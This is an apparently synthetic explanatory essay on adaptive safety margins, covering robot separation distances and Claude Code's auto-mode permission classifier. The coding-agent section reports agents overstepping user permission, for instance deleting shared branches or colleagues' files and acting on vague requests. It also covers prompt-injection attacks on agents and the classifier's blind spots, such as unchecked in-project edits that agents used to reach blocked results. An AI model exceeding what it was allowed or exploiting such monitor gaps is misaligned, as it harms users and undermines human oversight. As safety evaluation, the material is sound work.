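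Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, for driving in closed freeway lanes and for errors at junctions where people direct traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy.

These recalls document dangerous errors, but they don't measure how the new driving style changed total harm. Measuring that would require comparing crashes, injuries and hard braking per mile on similar roads before and after a software release. The crash counts would need to include collisions between other vehicles that had to react to the car. Waymo's 91% figure compares its cars with human drivers, so it can't show whether more cautious Waymo cars would have done better or worse.

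## Do robots stay safe around people when protective distances adapt?

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can nearly always stop without endangering anyone, unlike a car, which may be hit from behind if it stops in a traffic lane. So when people work near such a robot without a fence, engineers require it to be able to stop before a person reaches it. They call this *speed and separation monitoring*. A laser scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops when that distance becomes too short.

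Factories commonly apply the rule with fixed zones. According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot typically works at full speed while people are far away, slows down when someone enters a middle zone, and stops when someone enters an inner one. These systems don't measure walking speed, so the zones must be large enough for a person who approaches quickly. An adaptive system recalculates the distance many times a second and lets the robot work closer to people whenever it could still stop in time.

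### Calculating the protective distance

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share space with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its six terms. For a robot that brakes evenly, they add up to

*v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + ½*v*ᵣ*t*ₛ + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

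The first term is how far a person walking at speed *v*ₕ travels while the robot reacts (*t*ᵣ) and then stops (*t*ₛ). The second is how far the robot moves at speed *v*ᵣ before it starts to brake, and the third is its stopping distance. *C* allows for a hand or arm reaching into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z*ₕ and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

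If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). Both speeds are conventions, and a running person would exceed them.

Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. The table gives the first three terms in metres for this robot and shows two ways to shorten the distance. One uses the person's measured walking speed of 0.5 m/s. The other slows the robot to 0.6 m/s, so the same brakes stop it in 0.18 seconds.

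| | Person assumed at 1.6 m/s, robot at 1 m/s | Person measured at 0.5 m/s, robot at 1 m/s | Person assumed at 1.6 m/s, robot at 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Most of the original 0.89 metres comes from the assumption about how fast the person walks, so designers would like to replace that assumption with a measurement. But slowing the robot saves three quarters as much distance as measuring the person's speed would, and the distance that remains is still long enough if the person suddenly walks faster.

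A safe protective distance depends on accurate figures for the robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before allowances for the sensor, for a common robot arm with a top speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in that time would travel 0.25 metres, so it would have to be moving much more slowly to stop within 0.05 metres. At 5 m/s, the protective distance would be 0.44 metres.

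Stopping time is harder to predict for a robot that walks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. The study therefore bases the protective distance on the longest measured stopping time and describes that distance as bounded, not certified.

In 2025, the formula became part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the old. Part 2 of the new edition covers speed and separation monitoring in section 5.14.5 and gives the distance calculation in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The new edition also links the monitoring more explicitly to functional safety,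 the requirements for how reliably the protective parts of a control system must work.

### Measuring a speed and predicting a movement

The person's travel depends on how fast they walk during the next 0.4 seconds, but a sensor can only measure how fast they are walking now. A system that uses the measured speed in the formula therefore predicts that the person won't speed up. The robot's travel must also be predicted, but the controller commands its brakes, and engineers can test them.

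If the person in the example speeds up from 0.5 to 1.6 m/s just as the robot starts to react, they cover an extra 0.44 metres before it would have stopped, which uses up the entire saving. The robot would hit them while still moving at about 0.74 m/s, unless the other allowances happened to leave enough room.

People can't change speed instantly, so a designer could combine the measurement with a limit on acceleration. If we assume, for illustration, that nobody can accelerate faster than 3 m/s², the three terms add up to 0.69 metres. That is still shorter than the fixed distance but leaves enough room for someone who starts to hurry.

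Himmelsbach and colleagues read ISO/TS 15066 as permitting a live calculation of the protective distance from the speeds of both the robot and the person. ECHORD's *D7.1 Experimental results SAPARO* (2018) describes a system that does this using a pressure-sensitive floor to detect how fast and in which direction a person is walking. A projector displays the current zone around the robot. Using direction to shorten the distance is riskier than using speed, because the calculation adds no distance for a person who is walking away until they turn round.

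The formula has no term for what a person intends to do next, such as reach for a tool, and neither Himmelsbach and colleagues nor Hartmann and colleagues describe a provision for using forecasts of it. A designer who shortened the distance based on such a forecast would probably have to justify doing so separately, for example by proving a bound on the forecast's errors.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use a short-range prediction of how close a person and a robot will get. They argue that treating the person's speed as constant makes accurate prediction impossible and causes unnecessary stops. Their controller uses the person's acceleration to calculate the smallest gap that would occur during a worst-case stop by the robot. On average, the robot strayed 63% less from its planned path than with the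 comparison method. This is a good result for productivity, but path accuracy doesn't measure how often the prediction was wrong.

### How much time adaptive zones save

The largest gains come from better information about the robot. *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration through online scaling* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) simulated an arm with seven joints that moved between random points while a person walked around it and repeatedly came within its reach. The fixed zone was calculated as if the arm always needed 0.4 seconds to stop. Two adaptive methods calculated how quickly the arm could stop from its current position and speed. One tried ten possible stopping times in order, and the other searched for the shortest time the arm's motors allowed. All three methods assumed that the person walked towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

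The table shows the averages over 100 simulations for each method. Without interruptions, the task would have taken 10 seconds.

| | Fixed zone | Adaptive, ten stopping times | Adaptive, shortest stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | 29.2 s | 13.1 s | 12.1 s |
| Share of time robot stood still | 60.6% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| Number of stops | 3 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

The fixed zone extended 1.58 metres from the arm, beyond its reach of 0.86 metres, so the robot couldn't move while the person was within reach. With the better adaptive method, the zone shrank to about 0.3 metres, and the robot moved for 82% of the time the person was within reach.

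Adaptive distances produced a similar gain on a real robot arm. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024), 27 volunteers walked back and forth along a line on the floor while the robot did a 30-second task. Compared with the fixed zone, the better adaptive method cut the total time by 60.7% and the number of stops by 63.7%. The simpler adaptive method cut the time by 53.0%. The paper also describes an earlier design by Byner, Matthias and Ding (2019), which adjusts the robot's speed according to its distance from the person and its direction of motion.

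The two studies measure productivity convincingly, but neither compares safety outcomes. In both, a method counts as safe if it follows the formula. The volunteers were told to walk at a constant speed and ignore the robot, so the trial didn't test what happens when someone lunges for a falling part. A depth camera updated their positions only 20 times a second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 8 centimetres between updates.

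The adaptive method also exposes people to a moving robot for longer. If a robot stands still whenever someone is within reach, it can't strike them, even if its stopping time is wrong. The same error is much more likely to hurt someone when the robot keeps moving for most of that time, because it then relies on the calculation to avoid them.

Bricher and Müller's system adds some protection if the robot touches a person. It uses a depth camera and neural networks to locate body parts. As someone approaches, the robot slows to a speed at which a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest body part. In a screwdriving task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. The limit on force is a useful second safeguard, but it depends on the same camera as the first. If the network mistakes a head for a hand, the robot may move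 too fast for the part it hits. The researchers describe the work as a feasibility study with few participants and repetitions, and the system is not certified for use.

Mobile robots must account for their own movement as well as people's. In *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency*, Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022) criticise stopping a robot whenever its planned path crosses a worst-case area around a worker. They propose replacing the worst-case assumptions with live models of risk and of what the robot can do. Fraunhofer IESE, where Reich works, reports that an evaluation with the Japanese company Hitachi predicted a 20% cut in movement time when people and robots travel in similar directions. This is a forecast of time saved under favourable conditions, and it gives little information about what happens when a worker turns across the robot's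 path.

### When the system loses track of someone

In *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024) count mistakes as well as time saved. In their simulation, robots cross a 32-by-32 grid with a pedestrian corridor down the middle. Under the fixed rule, robots move at half speed throughout the corridor, even when it is empty. Under the adaptive rule, they move at full speed but may not enter the block of nine squares centred on any pedestrian.

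When the system knows exactly where everyone is, ten robots complete more trips under the adaptive rule than under the fixed speed limit, provided there are fewer than about 25 pedestrians. In a denser crowd, the personal zones block so much of the corridor that the fixed speed limit is faster. With blocks of 25 squares, the adaptive rule's advantage disappears at about nine pedestrians.

The researchers then made some of the position updates fail. The system calculated where a pedestrian whose update was missing might be and closed the squares around every location with a probability above a threshold. At a threshold of zero, a robot could never enter a pedestrian's zone by mistake, but the closed area could spread until nothing moved. With half of the updates missing, raising the threshold from 0.1% to 1% and then 10% let the robots complete more trips, but safety incidents increased faster.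 An incident means a robot entered a pedestrian's zone, not that it hit anyone.

Saffre and colleagues do not currently recommend this probabilistic version, because it would protect people less. The simulation probably also makes it look safer than it would be in practice. The system located missing pedestrians using almost exactly the same probabilities that the simulation used to move them, and it always detected when an update had failed. Real workers don't move according to a known distribution, and a faulty sensor may report an empty corridor without indicating a fault.

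A robot that is 99.9999% sure a worker is at least 8 metres away can act on that without knowing where the worker is. An estimate that the worker is 10 metres to the south is more precise but much less useful if it is only 85% certain. Designers should therefore prefer sensors that reliably rule out nearby people to sensors that usually give an exact position.

Mistaking a person for something else can be as dangerous as losing track of them. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose that robots keep a shorter protective distance from driverless delivery vehicles than from people, since hitting a vehicle causes only financial loss. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away, but clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. A pressure-sensitive floor can't tell people from vehicles by weight alone, because a worker carrying a load may put 60 kg on one foot, while a light vehicle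 may put 50 kg on each wheel. A system that mistakes a worker for a vehicle applies the shorter distance to that worker, so it should treat anything it can't identify as a person.

### Do needless stops lead workers to disable safeguards?

A robot arm that stops too often slows production but rarely hurts anyone. By the break-even condition, a shorter protective distance can therefore reduce total harm only if people don't respect the fixed one. Workers who lose time to needless stops may bypass the scanner or switch it off, which leaves them with no protection.

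Standards writers take this possibility seriously. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 extends Part 1 to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and an annex to Part 2 gives guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations. Companies also have a motive. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 75% of German firms that install robots said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

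This is evidence that bypassing is a recognised problem and that the standards have a commercial cost. It doesn't show how often workers bypass robot safeguards, or that needless stops are the reason. None of the trials above counted bypassed safeguards, so it is still unknown whether adaptive zones would reduce bypassing.

Whether an adaptive zone is safer than a fixed one depends heavily on how often workers disable each and how often the adaptive zone fails while switched on. Suppose workers disable a fixed zone on 5% of shifts, so that it fails to protect them in 5% of dangerous approaches. If they disable an adaptive zone on only 2% of shifts, it is safer overall as long as it fails in fewer than about 3% of dangerous approaches while switched on. A well-designed system should easily meet that threshold. But if workers disable the fixed zone on only one shift in 10,000, almost any weakness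 in the adaptive zone's risk estimator would outweigh the benefit of its being disabled less often.

Adaptive zones may not reduce the number of stops. In Scalera and colleagues' simulations, the robot stopped about twice as often with the better adaptive method as with the fixed zone, although each stop was much shorter. The trial with volunteers had the opposite result. If workers mind frequent interruptions more than long waits, they might be more tempted to switch off an adaptive zone.

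Engineers can also remove needless stops without letting a live estimate control the robot. Bajrami and colleagues installed a camera in two working production cells where people could trigger a stop just by walking past. The camera recorded people's movements over several shifts, and software replayed the recordings against protective zones of different sizes, then recommended the size that would lose the least working time. A large zone lets the robot move fast but is triggered by more passers-by, while a small one is triggered by fewer but may require the robot to slow down.

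In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells, a modest gain from a very small sample. The zone still had to satisfy the distance formula with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and a safety engineer reviewed the proposal before anything changed. A camera error could therefore lead to a poor recommendation, but it couldn't shorten the distance while the robot was running. The companies would not have allowed the camera into their cells without that protection.

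Bajrami and colleagues expect live adjustment to be considerably more demanding, because the camera would then have to meet the reliability requirements for safety equipment. Even for the offline method, they found no test customers beyond the two companies, and both were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers suggest choosing the zone before the robot goes into service.

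## Are coding agents safer when a classifier replaces approval prompts?

None of the robot trials counted how often workers bypass a safeguard. Makers of coding agents can count these bypasses because their software records every approval. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. One wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so these agents have traditionally required the user's approval before acting.

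Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this fixed margin for its coding agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. The prompts' only drawback is the time they take, so *c* is zero in the break-even condition. Replacing them therefore cannot reduce harm if users read each one carefully.

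Many users don't carefully check each command before approving it. They approved 93% of prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but that may be because the plans are poor rather than dangerous. The settings people choose are better evidence that many don't check each command. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

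Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another setting.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately, as do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier, a separate language model. It acts as the estimator but returns a verdict instead of a probability.

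Auto mode also suspends the broadest exemptions users have set, which tightens the safeguard for those users. For example, someone who had allowed every Python command in Manual mode loses that exemption, because a Python script can do almost anything.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives only a yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material before deciding. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, switching off logging and skipping a review. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action. If the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block it, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

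Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations. An agent that has overstepped might write that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, and this could sway the classifier. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, because a file or web page may contain text that an attacker planted. Without those results, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether that name came from a search or the agent made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wants. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

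After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. This limit prevents the agent from trying variants until one is allowed, but it returns the decision to the user, whose inattention was the reason for using a classifier. Some protections don't depend on the classifier. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, and by default no mode automatically approves a deletion that Claude Code recognises as affecting a critical folder. These fixed protections cover little, but a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, can add broader ones.

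### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees, on 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the second stage avoids about 8,100 false blocks and lets about 10 more dangerous actions through. That is worthwhile only if an average dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. A false block usually means one retry. Losing a production database does far more harm than 780 retries, though losing an old branch may do less. The first stage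 alone would be safer, unless its frequent false blocks led users to switch the classifier off.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loosely related request as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched all prompts off, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

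### The case for making it the default

By August, Anthropic was arguing that the average user does not review carefully. Its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how the decisions overlapped.

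| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review the commands the classifier allowed would have reduced its miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The benefit also depends on blocked commands staying blocked. If Claude Code had passed all 937 blocked commands to the testers, and they had decided as they did in the experiment, they would have refused 137. That is 13.0% of all the dangerous commands, slightly less than the share refused without a classifier.

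Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue plausibly explains the decline, but it can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts. Showing people fewer prompts may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

The study's design probably made human review look worse than it is in real work. The testers had no project or data of their own to lose in the test environment, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. They also knew less about the project than its owner would. The planted command suited the classifier because its text made the danger clear. These biases could explain part of the difference, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

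Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers leave it running longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, particularly on attacks.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker than it first appears. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, Anthropic reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. These figures are not rates for all sessions. "Serious" means at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a model graded the harm. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and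 come from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm. Auto mode was also optional for most users at the time, so those who chose it may have been doing different work. Even a comparison of all sessions would have to account for their length, because an agent has more chances to do harm in a longer unattended session. Letting sessions run longer unattended may be a form of risk compensation.

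Anthropic also cites the classifier's use at Gusto, where it blocks something in about 10% of sessions, as evidence that it is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would need to check what the classifier blocked at Gusto before counting those blocks as prevented harm.

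### Deliberate attacks

Attackers may hide instructions in a file or web page, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios of this kind, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But even with all safeguards off, attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once per 720 attempts. The models' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of the result. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them less effective against newer ones.

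The same evaluation gives better evidence for automatic checking in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where the success rate fell from 19.0% with full access to 5.8% with automatic review. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that attacks in a later outside test succeeded up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic described the behaviour as working as designed.

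### Permission that nobody stated

Classifiers make many more mistakes when a command looks routine and is wrong only because the user would not have allowed it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to do things like cancel jobs or delete old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission.

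Some of these never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. Auto mode treats such edits as low-risk based on a fixed assumption about where danger comes from, without a live estimate of their risk. The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed, missing 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 32% of the permitted ones.

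In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on three products. They then added to each request a sentence stating exactly what the agent was allowed to change, and had the products recheck the same actions.

| Checker | Misses, original request | False blocks, original request | Misses, permission stated | False blocks, permission stated |
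|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. The samples are small, and verdicts varied between runs. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions in the first run, then 10 and 16 in two repeat runs on the same actions.

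In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. If the agent deletes a colleague's files, it breaks a rule that neither it nor the checker could have read. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke rules that were unavailable to both in this way.

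These results are therefore compatible with Anthropic's. In the experiment with testers, the commands themselves were dangerous, and a model that knows what commands do can recognise that. In AmPermBench, the commands are ordinary, and whether they are dangerous depends on what the user would have wanted. The 17% miss rate from March falls between the rates for these two tests, since those actions came from real work and most of the misses involved consent. If half of a team's dangerous actions were obvious and half broke unstated rules, Claude Code's checker would miss about a third of them, based on its 11% and 54% miss rates.

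Human review may also be most useful when rules are unstated. A project's owner knows which files belong to colleagues, so they can judge whether to approve an action that affects those files. Anthropic's testers lacked that advantage because they worked on a project that wasn't theirs. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested human reviewers on these tasks, so we don't know whether a tired project owner would miss more or less than the 54% the classifier missed.

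Agents don't reliably make up for missing approval prompts by being more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software operations task, with 32 versions of each request and no approval prompts. The agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. They acted almost as often when the request placed the action on a shared production system, where mistakes are harder to undo. The benchmark overrepresents vague requests, so these rates don't apply to everyday work, but they show that agents often guess when a request is vague and nothing stops them.

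### Putting permission in writing

Stating the permission helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. But the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users would leave things out, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken instructions.

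Using a stronger model did not remove the need to state the permission. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found a similar fault in a small model that had to give its verdict in a structured format. It returned no usable decision in about three quarters of cases, and each failure blocked the action. A checker that blocks whenever it fails to answer would score well on a test that counts only prevented harm.

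When Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure, showing the checker the results of earlier commands reduced misses only if the permission was stated. The miss rate went from 58% to 62% under the original requests, but fell from 9% to 2% with the permission stated. The improvement was largest for cancelling jobs, where a command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Misses in those cases fell from 60% to 4%. Auto mode withholds earlier results to protect the classifier from planted text, so it gives up some accuracy on ordinary mistakes for better protection against attacks.

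Codex also sometimes let a moderate risk estimate override a limit that the user had set explicitly. Its checker rates both how well the user's request authorises an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the permission stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Designers of any adaptive margin can prevent this error by making a stated prohibition part of the fixed floor.

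Jing and colleagues tested whether checkers can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones when given the relevant evidence. Each of their 50 scenarios places the same action, such as a refund, in two situations where it is permitted and two where it isn't. Two of the eight systems tested judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, which checks content against a fixed list of unsafe topics, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A model can therefore apply a stated permission well, but only if it judges whether the action is permitted rather than how dangerous the subject sounds.

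Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues' best model wrongly approved one of 1,215 requests from public access-control examples. A second reviewer with a veto caught that mistake but also rejected 171 legitimate requests, more than a fifth of all the legitimate ones. Users who face that many refusals may well turn the checks off.

Classifiers can miss fewer violations and interrupt fewer harmless actions when general rules spell out their boundaries. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that check each action against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence definitions, a model called Jev caught 89% of violations but interrupted 31% of harmless actions. Each rule rarely caused a false alarm, but 23 rules applied to every action, so the false alarms added up. When the rules included examples of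 what does and doesn't count, Jev caught 98% of violations and interrupted 5% of harmless actions. On new scenarios, it caught 96% and interrupted 7%.

Auto mode's second stage reduces false blocks but increases misses, whereas Beno's examples reduced both by giving the model information it had lacked. Beno works on a commercial product of this kind. Language models wrote the test cases, so performance may be lower in real projects. The models returned probabilities, but Beno didn't show that these were calibrated and applied the same 50% threshold to every rule, regardless of how much harm a violation could do.

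General rules still permit many actions that a particular task doesn't need. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing whether safeguards would allow actions that the agent might have proposed but didn't. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200, and the test also checks whether the safeguard would let it send money to a stranger. The paper weighted each unnecessary action by its potential harm, from 1 for a lookup to 27 for an irreversible payment.

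By this measure, auto mode left 30% of the unneeded access open, compared with 8% to 13% for four other safeguards. A fixed list of the tools needed for each task, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have left 36% open. The comparison is rough because the tasks came from banking, travel and office work rather than coding, and because auto mode's score covers only the actions its agent issued. It still suggests that auto mode depends heavily on the agent not proposing harmful actions.

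### Checking what a command does

A checker can also misjudge a command because the danger is in code that the command runs. For example, `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. Another model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

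The group tested it on 102 tasks in which a project tool secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Harm occurred in 63% of tasks with auto mode's classifier and in 7% when Caper replaced it within Claude Code. On 682 broader tasks, the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers used the same models in both conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that observing a command's effects helps. However, the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models.

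Predicting a command's effects from the code worked less well than observing them. With prediction, harm fell to 4%, but the checker blocked 62% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. With observation, harm was 8% and false blocks were 1%. Caper's approach works only for effects it can reverse. A message sent to an outside server can't be recalled, so the test environment has no network access. A program could also run harmlessly during the test and cause harm later.

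### How people answer the remaining questions

Some systems send doubtful actions to a person, so their safety depends on how that person responds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model had flagged, and the third wrote standing rules in advance.

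| | Approved every action | Model checked first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted to approve every action. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that people were more careful when they saw fewer prompts.

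Letting people write their own rules did not solve the problem, because they put off most of the decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions in this group that went ahead had no prompt. Yan did not assign some of the later participants to this group at random, which makes the comparison less reliable.

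Even so, people in Yan's study refused far more often than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They answered at most 18 plain-language prompts about money, messages and privacy, while Anthropic's testers judged the text of commands during a coding session. Refusals also varied with the type of action. Among people asked to approve every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unnecessary call to the airport.

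## Do people and agents use up the safety they gain?

A safeguard can work as designed and still prevent less harm than expected, because people behave differently once they have it. Drivers with better brakes may follow other cars more closely, and a developer whose coding agent has a good checker may leave the agent running all night. This is called *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because one feels, or is, better protected.

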